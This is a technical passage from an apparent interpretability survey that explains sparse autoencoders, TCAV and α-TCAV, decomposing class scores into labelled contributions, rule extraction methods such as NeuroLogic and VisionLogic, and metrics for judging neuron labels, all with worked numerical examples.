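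### Directions found without labels

Probes and CAVs can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It learns a large set of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, usually several times as many as there are units, and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(W h + b)$$

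The encoder, on the right, computes how strongly each direction is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of the strengths can be exactly zero. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots)$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstructed vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions. The directions usually have to have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. The penalty also makes the strengths come out too low, which several newer versions avoid. One of them drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

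At this point the directions have only numbers, so researchers label them the same way they label units, usually by looking at the inputs on which a direction is strongest. Many of these directions have a clearer single meaning than the units do.

The main worry is that several sparse descriptions may fit the same activations. In the earlier example, snow moved the two units along (1, 1), a dog along (1, −1) and water along (1, 0). A picture with snow and a dog has the activations (2, 0), the same as a picture with twice the usual amount of water. With directions of length 1, the correct description uses two directions with a total strength of about 2.83, while water alone uses one direction with a strength of 2. The training objective therefore favours water. In a layer with thousands of units, the directions are usually closer to being at right angles to each other, but *Understanding AI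 from the Inside* considers some such ambiguity unavoidable in large language models.

The survey also lists several problems observed in practice. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the directions are almost never active. A general feature can stop responding where a more specific one takes over. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not respond to "short" because that word has its own feature. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. If researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features reappear. The survey recommends probes or other supervised methods for predicates that someone can already name, and autoencoders are more useful for discovering new ones.

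### Testing with concept activation vectors

We can find a direction that matches stripes without knowing whether stripes have anything to do with the class "zebra". Kim and her co-authors developed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to test for such a connection.

1. Choose a layer and train a CAV $v$ for the predicate, using example pictures and random pictures.
2. Take a picture $x$ of the class. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. This is a list with one number per unit, which gives the rate at which the class score rises as that unit's activation rises.
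3. Multiply the gradient by the CAV, entry by entry, and add up the results. This is the sensitivity $S(x)$, the rate at which the class score $g$ changes when the activations move a tiny distance along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

4. Repeat this for every available picture of the class. The TCAV score is the share of them with a positive sensitivity:

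$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{pictures of the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{all pictures of the class}}$$

5. Train the CAV again with other random pictures, typically 500 times in all, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Discard the result if it doesn't.

Suppose that a layer has two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are three pictures of the class.

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity |
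|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If the third gradient were (−100, 0), the third sensitivity would be −60 and the average would fall from about 0.07 to about −20, but the score would still be 2/3. A predicate that raises the class score by a negligible amount on every input gets a perfect 1. A sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative sensitivity, so a predicate with no influence can get the same score as one that always lowers the class score.

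The fifth step is necessary because any set of pictures produces a CAV, even a set of unrelated pictures. The test removed some misleading results. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test, and among the CAVs that passed, stripes were always the most important texture. But the test doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a small one can pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Only the random pictures change between runs, so if the example pictures of stripes share some other property, the result will be stable and still wrong.

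Kim and her co-authors applied TCAV to two widely used image networks. Red was important for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, arms were more important than the other predicates they tried, which agrees with an earlier finding that a network's idealised picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. "Female" was relevant to the class "apron", although neither network was trained to recognise gender.

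They also tested the method where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then removed the words and measured the accuracy. A network that still did well must have been relying on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture got the higher TCAV score each time. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the words were wrong more often, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. Fifty people tried to answer the same question using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most, and were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This is encouraging for TCAV, but a caption is easy to separate from the rest of a picture. They could make examples of captions by shuffling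 all the other pixels, and there is no comparable way to isolate snow.

### What a gradient says about use

Unlike a probe, TCAV measures how sensitive the network's output is to a direction, using the gradient of the network's own computation. In Geiger et al.'s three-unit network, unit A stores $i + j$ but has an output weight of zero. The gradient of the output with respect to the units is (0, 1, 0), so the sensitivity along unit A is 0, which is correct because the network doesn't use that unit.

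Like unit A, the direction $B - C$ matches $i + j$ without error, since $B = i + j + k$ and $C = k$, and its sensitivity is positive. Training a probe could produce either direction, or any mixture of the two, with a perfect score. The sensitivity therefore describes the direction, and it applies to the predicate only if the network represents the predicate along that direction.

In the last hidden layer, the gradient can add very little. In many classifiers the class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, $g = w \cdot h + b$. The gradient is then $w$ for every picture, so all sensitivities are equal and the TCAV score is 0 or 1, even for a CAV trained on random pictures. If the CAV is a difference of means, the sensitivity is, up to scaling,

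$$w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \text{average } g \text{ with the predicate} - \text{average } g \text{ without it}$$

A TCAV score of 1 for snow and "ski resort" would mean that the pictures with snow have a higher average score for "ski resort" than the random pictures. Anyone could learn this from the network's outputs alone, and it would be true even if the network relied only on the skiers in those pictures. In earlier layers the gradient varies from picture to picture and depends on more of the network's computation, but a high TCAV score for snow can still be due to the skiers.

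A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the class score rises with a snow feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. On a picture where the feature is at 5, the sensitivity is 0, although removing the feature would lower the score. Sensitivity can also be positive when the predicate is false of the picture. For example, adding red to a picture of a yellow fire engine may raise the "fire engine" score, but red can't be the reason for the classification. So a TCAV score is evidence about how the network uses a predicate, because it predicts the effect of a tiny change, but it gives little evidence of the reason for any one answer.

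### Three documented problems

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) studied three ways CAVs can mislead. Many of its experiments use Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes, because it let the researchers choose which properties defined each class.

A concept activation vector (CAV), the direction matched to a predicate, can give different answers in different layers. A proof shows that a push along the CAV in one layer can have the same effect as a push along the CAV in a later layer for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats itself exactly once per step along the first CAV. Real networks are not expected to have that form, so TCAV scores, which measure a concept's influence on a class, can disagree between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" suggested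 a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although classifiers could detect shapes in every layer with an accuracy above 93%. In ResNet-50, an image network, stripes seemed to favour "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

To measure how often layers disagree, they scored each pair of predicate and class from 0 (half the layers point each way) to 1 (all layers agree). If three layers out of four agree, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ResNet-50. Complete disagreement was rare, but 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower. An analyst who looks at only one layer has a fair chance of reaching a conclusion that conflicts with the result from another layer. *E-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a way to approximate TCAV scores with less computation, also reports that layers disagree.

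The second problem is entanglement, where the CAV for one predicate also contains another. Nicolson and his colleagues trained one network on a version of Elements where colours and shapes were independent, and another on a version where only triangles were red. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores only for stripes and triangles, as it should. The second also had a high score for red. It classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, so they concluded that it probably didn't use red and that the score was misleading. This seems likely but isn't certain, because a red shape in that dataset is always a triangle, so a network could use red as additional evidence of a triangle without making a mistake. CAVs also contain what a predicate rules out. The CAV for red pointed partly away from blue and green, because a shape has only one colour.

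*ICON decomposition* (2026), which presents a method for auditing several predicates at once, describes the same weakness more generally, noting that the score for one predicate includes the contributions of the predicates it is correlated with. Nicolson and his colleagues recommend checking whether the CAVs of related predicates point in similar directions. This can reveal entanglement only with predicates that someone has thought of.

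The third problem is that a CAV can depend on position. Fong and Vedaldi's method has one weight for each channel, but a CAV for a convolutional layer normally has one for each channel at each position. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, the weights on the right will be close to zero, and the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and his colleagues suggest plotting the size of the weights at each position to check for this. They also used position-dependent CAVs to study what a network had learned. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for stripes and triangles on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. This showed that the network's response to these properties depended on where they were.

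### Why more pictures may not steady the score

The random pictures also add some noise. Wenkmann and Garreau note that the same analysis can give a TCAV score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next. They prove, under mild conditions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models confirmed this. The variance of each input's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

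As more random pictures are used, the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero, where the slightest change in the CAV can reverse the sign. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures of zebras, 50 have a clearly positive sensitivity, 10 have a clearly negative one, and the other 40 would be at exactly zero if the CAV were perfect. A real CAV is always slightly off. If the 40 pictures have similar gradients, their sensitivities will be all positive or all negative, giving a TCAV score of 0.9 or 0.5. More random pictures make the error in the CAV smaller, but even a tiny error can still make those 40 sensitivities positive or negative.

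If the true sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, the sign of the measured sensitivity eventually settles, but this may take a very large number of pictures. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) models the measured sensitivity as the true value $\mu$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pictures. The probability that the measured sensitivity is positive is then $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $\mu$ is 1% of $\sigma$, this probability is 54% with 100 pictures and only 84% with 10,000. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, it is 50% for any number of pictures.

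### Averaging and α-TCAV

Kim and her co-authors recommended running TCAV several times and averaging the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau later showed that the variance of the average over $s$ independent runs falls as $1/s$. In the zebra example, the score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and averaging 25 runs reduces this to 0.04. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random pictures among many runs of modest size. For a stable direction, for example to steer a model, they recommend putting all the pictures into one run and using the difference of means. Another group measured this method as about 46 times faster than a trained classifier.

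Splitting the pictures makes each run's CAV noisier. Suppose an input's true sensitivity would be two standard errors above zero with all the pictures in one run. It then counts as positive with a probability of $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. With the pictures split among 25 runs, it is only 0.4 standard errors above zero in each, and counts as positive in about $\Phi(0.4)$, or 66%, of them. Averaging more runs makes the estimate of 66% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 98%. Schnoor and his colleagues therefore argue against splitting.

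Their alternative, α-TCAV, trains one CAV on all the pictures and replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Let $\tau(x)$ be the standard error of the sensitivity for input $x$. The score is the average over the class of

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa \, \frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharp the transition from 0 to 1 is. An input with a sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5 instead of flipping between 0 and 1. With a very large $\kappa$, this becomes ordinary TCAV. With $\kappa = 1$, each contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measurement and no prior opinion either way. In the example with sensitivities of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6, a standard error of 0.4 for each would give contributions of 0.93, 0.69 and 0.07. The score would be 0.56 instead of 0.67, mainly because the second picture is only weak evidence.

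With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the α-TCAV score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs, but less variance. For an input with no true sensitivity, ordinary TCAV has a variance of 0.25, an average over five runs has 0.05, and the matching version of α-TCAV has about 0.03. The sharper version with $\kappa = 1$ has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.08, which doesn't shrink with more data either. α-TCAV therefore reduces the score's variance but doesn't eliminate it. The score also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because with enough pictures even a tiny sensitivity is many standard errors from zero.

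Schnoor and his colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 repetitions of each analysis. Ordinary TCAV scores varied the most. Smoothing hardly changed which attributes ranked highest, so its main benefit is to represent the uncertainty more accurately. They also compared two ways of choosing the examples for an attribute, either pooling all the birds or comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and then averaging over species. The scores could differ considerably, because when an attribute is common in some species and rare in others, the pooled CAV partly reflects the species.

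## How do labelled features become an explanation of one decision?

A label such as "snow" describes how a feature behaves over many pictures. To explain why a network classified one photograph as a ski resort, we also need to know how much the feature added to the "ski resort" score on that photograph. In the last layer of most classifiers, we can calculate this by multiplying the feature's activation by its weight for "ski resort".

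### Adding up contributions

Written out unit by unit, the last layer's score for class $k$ is

$$g_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, h_j$$

Each product $w_{kj} h_j$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to class $k$. Suppose the snow unit has an activation of 2 on a photograph and a weight of 1.5 for "ski resort", so it contributes 3.0. A mountain unit contributes 1.0, and the units without labels contribute a total of 2.5. Leaving out the constant $b_k$, the score is 6.5. The labelled units account for 4.0 of it, or 62%, and the snow unit alone accounts for 46%.

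Unlike the sensitivity in TCAV, a contribution depends on how active the feature is on this picture. If the snow unit is off, it contributes nothing, however large its weight.

The percentages need some care, though. The 2.5 from the unlabelled units could consist of +6.0 from some and −3.5 from others, in which case the labelled units supplied only 4.0 of the 10.0 points in the class's favour. And a class doesn't win by having a high score, but by having a higher score than the others. Suppose the runner-up is "igloo":

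| Source | "Ski resort" | "Igloo" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow unit | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| mountain unit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| unlabelled units | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| total | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

Snow makes up almost half of the ski resort score but only 13% of its lead over igloo, because snow supports both classes. It helps explain why the network classified the image as a snowy place, but the mountain unit does more to explain why it classified it as a ski resort rather than an igloo.

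### Interpretable basis decomposition

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses the same sum to split a class score into contributions from labelled directions.

1. Train a linear probe for each of 660 objects and object parts, using photographs in which people had outlined them. Centre each probe's weights and scale them to length 1 to get a direction $q_i$.
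2. Approximate the weight vector of the class by a sum of a few of these directions, with a residual $r$ for whatever is left over:

$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

At each step, the search adds the direction that leaves the smallest residual. It uses only positive coefficients $s_i$ because "not a sofa" is harder to interpret than "sofa".

3. Multiply both sides by the activations of the picture:

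$$w_k \cdot h = s_1 (q_1 \cdot h) + \dots + s_n (q_n \cdot h) + r \cdot h$$

Each term is the contribution of one labelled direction. Since $h$ is an average over positions in the picture, each term also has a heatmap of how much each position contributed to it. If every direction is a single unit labelled by network dissection, this sum is the same as the one in the ski resort example.

For one picture of a topiary garden, the largest contributions came from "hedge" (21%), "palm" (8%) and "tail" (7%), with smaller ones from "brush", "sculpture", "sheep" and "flower". "Tail" and "sheep" are plausible because gardeners often cut topiary into the shape of animals. The residual, the share the labels did not cover, was 46%. For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the average residual was 65.9%, so the labels covered only about a third. Zhou and colleagues point out that a bigger dictionary might not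 cover the rest, because a network may rely on visual features that correspond to no human concept.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) uses "completeness" to mean that the contributions add up to the score, apart from the constant. This holds whatever the labels are. Suppose a layer has two units, a class has weights (2, 1) and a picture has activations (3, 0.5), which gives a score of 6.5. If the dictionary contains "snow" as (1, 0) and "mountain" as (0, 1), snow contributes 6.0 and mountain 0.5. If we add a third direction, "piste", that points the same way as (2, 1), the search picks it first and nothing is left over. The explanation becomes 100% piste, which is as complete as the first explanation. A small residual isn't evidence for the labels either. In a layer with 512 units, any 512 independent directions could reproduce the weight vector exactly if negative coefficients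 were allowed, even with randomly assigned labels.

Some of the results are hard to interpret for this reason. On a picture of a crosswalk, the "airplane" direction in VGG-16 was among the main contributors to the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. But perhaps the direction responds to painted tarmac, which runways and crosswalks share. In that case the network's reason would be fine and only the label would be wrong, though the direction's contribution would be the same.

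They also asked crowd workers which of two explanations for the same answer was more reasonable, and the workers preferred these decompositions to plain heatmaps and to lists of labelled units. One worker gave the reason "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room". This test measures how well an explanation fits people's expectations, so a correct explanation would do badly if the network relied on airplanes to recognise crosswalks.

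The sum is exact only where the rest of the computation is linear, which usually means the last layer. *FaCT* (2025) presents a network designed so that its scores also split exactly into contributions from concepts in earlier layers. Removing only a few of the concepts with the largest contributions sharply reduced its accuracy.

### Why a sum may not be enough

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, object that a sum over predicates can't express some simple decisions. Suppose that symptoms A and B together are enough for a diagnosis, and so are C and D, but no other pair is enough. No fixed weights for the symptoms can reproduce this rule. A + B and C + D would each have to reach the threshold for a diagnosis, so the four weights would total at least twice the threshold. But A + C and B + D would each have to fall short of it, so the same four weights would total less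 than twice the threshold.

A neural network can still make this diagnosis with a linear last layer if an earlier layer has combined the symptoms, for example in a unit that is active only when A and B are both present. The last layer's output is then an exact sum of contributions from the units, even though it can't be split into a separate contribution from each symptom.

A predicate's contribution also doesn't show whether the predicate was sufficient or necessary for the decision. For example, it doesn't show whether the network diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever, or only in people with a fever. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili propose measuring sufficiency and necessity directly, and arranging the predicates in a decision tree instead of a sum. Others extract logical rules from the network.

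### NeuroLogic

People were extracting rules from neural networks well before deep learning. The older methods that use the network's internals usually derive rules for each layer and then substitute them into one another, which becomes unmanageable beyond very small networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) avoids the substitution by working on one layer at a time.

1. For each unit and each class, find the threshold $t$ with the highest purity:

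$$\text{purity}(t) = \text{share of the class with } h_j \ge t \;+\; \text{share of other inputs with } h_j < t$$

A unit that is above the threshold on 90% of ski resorts and below it on 80% of everything else has a purity of 1.7. A useless unit gets 1 and a perfect one gets 2.

2. Keep the units with the highest purity for the class. Each becomes a "hidden predicate", which is true if the activation reaches the threshold and false otherwise.
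3. Record which combinations of true and false occur in the class, and join them with OR. If ski resorts produce only the patterns (true, true, false) and (true, true, true), the rule is

$$(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \neg p_3) \vee (p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge p_3) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ski resort}$$

4. Simplify the rules with a decision tree. Here $p_3$ makes no difference, so $p_1 \wedge p_2$ is enough.
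5. Ground each hidden predicate, meaning find out what in the input makes it true.

Before step 5, a hidden predicate means only that, for example, unit 12 has an activation of at least 2, which people can't check by looking at a photograph. Steps 1 to 4 require no words, and a user can choose any method for step 5.

The main test used DistilBERT, a six-layer language model, to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules from the first layer were right for only 38.9% of tweets, while rules from the last layer were right for 80.58%, almost the same as the network's own 80.59%. The last-layer rules had 20 to 38 clauses per emotion and about five hidden predicates per clause. It is easiest to match the network's accuracy at the last layer, because by then the network has nearly finished separating the four emotions.

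To connect the rules to words in the input, Geng and colleagues masked words and checked whether the rule for sadness stopped applying. The words that mattered included "the", "of" and "when" in the first layer, and were words like "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare" in the last. When used to detect sad tweets, the extracted words had an F1 score of 0.499. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are sad with the share of sad tweets that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. A standard dictionary of emotional words scored lower, at 0.297, but the extracted words evidently capture only part of what the hidden predicates do.

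### VisionLogic

*VISIONLOGIC* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to image networks and puts more work into the grounding. The current version of the method sorts the last layer's features by their contribution to the predicted class. It then adds up the features' contributions one by one, for all classes at once, until the predicted class has the highest total. Each selected feature gets a threshold for that class, equal to the lowest activation at which it was selected.

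The selected sets were small, with a median of three features per picture for one vision transformer, seven for another, and one for ResNet-50. Many features were active far more often than they were selected. For example, one feature was active on 78% of the pictures in its class but selected for only 10%.

However, a small set can leave out what decided the case. In the ski resort example, the method would stop after the snow unit because 3.0 already exceeds 2.8, even though snow contributes only 0.2 of the final lead of 1.5.

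To ground a hidden predicate, VisionLogic blurs a region of the picture and checks whether the activation falls below the threshold. If it doesn't, the method tries a larger region. A person then looks at the regions found in many pictures and names what they have in common. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that something in the region keeps the hidden predicate true. But it doesn't show which feature of the region matters, so the name may be wrong. Blurring a fox's ears also removes two triangles, some orange fur and a sharp outline against the background. In ResNet, removing either "fox's ears" or "church tops" turned off the same hidden predicate. Geng and colleagues suggest that the triangular shape may be the reason, in which case neither name is right.

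Some groundings were also uninformative. The top-ranked hidden predicates for "church" and "squirrel" stayed true when any one part of the object was masked, and became false only when the whole object was masked. A listener learns very little from being told that the network returned "church" because of the church in the image.

### How much of the network the rules keep

The earliest versions of both papers also used the rules as classifiers for images. These are the accuracies, with the tweets for comparison:

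| Rules | Network and task | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | DistilBERT, tweets | 80.59% | 80.58% |
| NeuroLogic | small network, handwritten digits | 97.64% | 89.38% |
| NeuroLogic | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.13% | 71.27% |
| VisionLogic | ResNet, ImageNet | 80.86% | 57.83% |
| VisionLogic | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 83.76% | 67.30% |
| VisionLogic | ViT, ImageNet | 81.07% | 64.95% |
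| VisionLogic | Swin, ImageNet | 81.47% | 64.56% |

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even the lowest of these figures is far above chance. But the rules can be too long for people to read in practice. For the digits, NeuroLogic needed an average of about 1,640 clauses per class.

An explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so the right measure is fidelity, not accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network return the same class. Two classifiers that are each right 80.6% of the time could agree on as few as 61% of inputs if they never erred on the same one. VisionLogic's rules agreed with their networks on 62% to 72% of pictures. On four small benchmarks with simple inputs, NeuroLogic's fidelity was 90% to 93%. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "fidelity" in this literature often refers to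 agreement with the training data, not with the network, so readers may need to check each paper's definition.

### Names given by people

In an earlier approach, people did all the naming. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) worked with a network that identifies bird species. They trained a small add-on network to reproduce each class score from five features instead of 4,096, with almost no loss of accuracy. For each picture, they kept the fewest features that made up 90% of the positive contributions and drew a heatmap for each feature. Five people then sorted the heatmaps for 12 species into groups and named the groups.

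This summarizes how the network treats a whole class. Going by one person's names for the features, 88% of the network's answers for the black-capped vireo were based on the eye alone. Someone who knows birds could judge whether the eye is enough to identify the species.

For most species, though, people left 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, often because the highlighted area was background or the edge of the picture. They largely agreed on which ones to leave out, but agreed less on the words for the rest. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues paired up the groups that two people had made, the names meant the same thing, as with "beak" and "nose", for only 57% of the heatmaps. The figure was 98% if one name only had to include the other, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". The researchers concluded that the exact words "should not be trusted" to be consistent between people. So the same contribution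 on the same picture can be attributed to the wing or to the wing and the eye, depending on who did the naming.

### A faithful rule with the wrong name

Measuring fidelity can't settle such disagreements, because the calculation doesn't use the names. Suppose a rule returns "ski resort" whenever unit 12 has an activation of at least 2, and two people propose different names for this hidden predicate. The rule has the same fidelity under either name.

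| Picture | Unit 12 | At least 2? | Network's answer | "Snow"? | "White ground"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ski lift | 4.1 | yes | ski resort | yes | yes |
| chalet in winter | 3.2 | yes | ski resort | yes | yes |
| piste at noon | 2.6 | yes | ski resort | yes | yes |
| hotel pool | 0.7 | no | other | no | no |
| pine forest in summer | 0.3 | no | other | no | no |

The rule agrees with the network on all five pictures, and both names fit the threshold perfectly. If we add a picture of a salt flat, on which unit 12 has an activation of 2.9, the network returns "ski resort". The rule still agrees with the network on all six pictures, because it uses the activation rather than the name. But the name "snow" is now wrong for one of the six, and anyone told that the network recognises ski resorts by their snow would have predicted the wrong answer for the salt flat.

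The remedy is to score the rule with the names in place. Someone judges whether each name is true of each picture, applies the rule to those judgements instead of the activations, and compares the results with the network's classifications. This is practical in simple settings. In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), a language model used 20 examples to name the placeholder predicates in rules about coloured shapes, and the final rules, such as "positive if something is red", had perfect precision and recall. NeuroLogic's digit experiment included a similar check with pixel templates instead of words, and replacing the hidden predicates with the templates lowered the accuracy to 83.44%.

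For natural pictures, reading the predicates' names literally often shows that the explanation is incomplete. One NeuroLogic rule for ResNet-50 was that a nose, ears and legs imply an English springer. The rule fitted all 892 springer pictures it was tested on, but a poodle also has a nose, ears and legs. If the hidden predicates distinguish springers from poodles, they must respond to something more specific than their names suggest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from vision transformers. One such rule is that a picture shows a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. A beach has none of these either, so the rule can work only if the list of possible answers is short.

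Pictures that almost satisfy a rule, or near misses, are the most useful for such checks. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) provides a dataset of them. One of its rules requires a traffic light and exactly one of a bicycle, a bus or a train, and the near misses change a single condition. The salt flat in the table above is also a near miss.

### Training a network on stated predicates

One can also train a network to base its classifications on predicates that people chose in advance, instead of naming its features afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network estimates whether each predicate on a list is true, and the second part computes the class from those estimates. Training penalises errors in both. If the second part is linear, the class score is again an exact sum of contributions, each labelled with the predicate that its variable was trained to estimate. *Scaling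 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model with eight billion parameters and over 33,000 concepts, and reports whatever the concepts don't account for as a separate term. The labels can still be incomplete, because an estimate is a graded number and can encode more than its predicate, a problem called leakage. For example, a "sports" variable could be 0.9 for texts about men's sport and 0.8 for texts about women's sport, and the second part of the network could use the difference. As Madsen and colleagues explain, the contribution of such a variable correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the variable, but the label "sports" omits that the variable also encodes gender.

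## When is a match strong enough to believe the label?

Every labelling method keeps the label with the best score, but the methods use different scores, which can rank the same labels differently. Network dissection uses IoU, INVERT uses AUC, concept induction uses coverage, and most methods based on language models use a correlation. A high score can also arise by chance, either from the particular test pictures or from trying 1,825 predicates and keeping the best. Some scores are about as high for an untrained network with random weights.

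### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare scores on an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit.

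| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because both are true of every picture that activates the unit. "Is a photograph" would get a perfect score too. Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because the unit is active on every dog and every cat. Only the IoU is highest for "pet" alone. (These definitions treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation. Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the predicate swap the two names.)

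A common way to check a label is to see whether it fits the pictures that activate the unit most. This measures only recall, so it can't reveal that a label is too broad. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) still computes two of its three kinds of score only on the pictures that activate a feature most. One of those two is the IoU between the area where the feature is active and the area the label describes. It can expose a label that covers too much of those pictures, but not one that also fits thousands of pictures on which the feature is off.

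### Deleting and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that can be applied to any score. Both tests start with a unit, its correct label, and a record of which inputs the label applies to.

1. *Missing labels*: delete each "true" from the record with a probability of one half. The label is now too narrow, as if "pet" had become "dog".
2. *Extra labels*: change randomly chosen "false" entries to "true" until there are about twice as many as before. The label is now too broad, as if "pet" had become "animal".

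Both changes make the label worse, so a sound score should fall. They tried 18 scores on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their predicate perfectly. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, and to pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. This is a lenient standard, but only five scores passed everything: ordinary (Pearson) correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. When they doubled the labels, recall didn't fall for any unit.

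Most of the failures come from rare predicates. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures and a unit is on for exactly the 10 that contain a pet. The scores are then:

| Score | Correct label | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC (as in INVERT) | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
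| correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of pictures on which the unit and the label agree. It hardly changes because nearly all of the 10,000 pictures have no pet and leave the unit off, which counts as agreement. The IoU excludes these pictures. If the predicate were true of half of all pictures, deleting half of the labels would lower accuracy to 0.75, an obvious drop. In the simulations, every score except recall passed the extra-labels test for units that were on for more than 10% of inputs. But many units are on far less often, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce rarely active features.

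This explains some of the odd results in earlier sections. Coverage in concept induction is the same measure as accuracy, so a label with a coverage of 0.999 could still fit none of the new pictures. INVERT's AUC drops only slightly when a label leaves out some of the inputs that activate a unit, so INVERT tends to choose narrow labels unless the user sets a minimum size. For the same reason, the AUC would hardly penalise a label that names only one meaning of a polysemantic unit.

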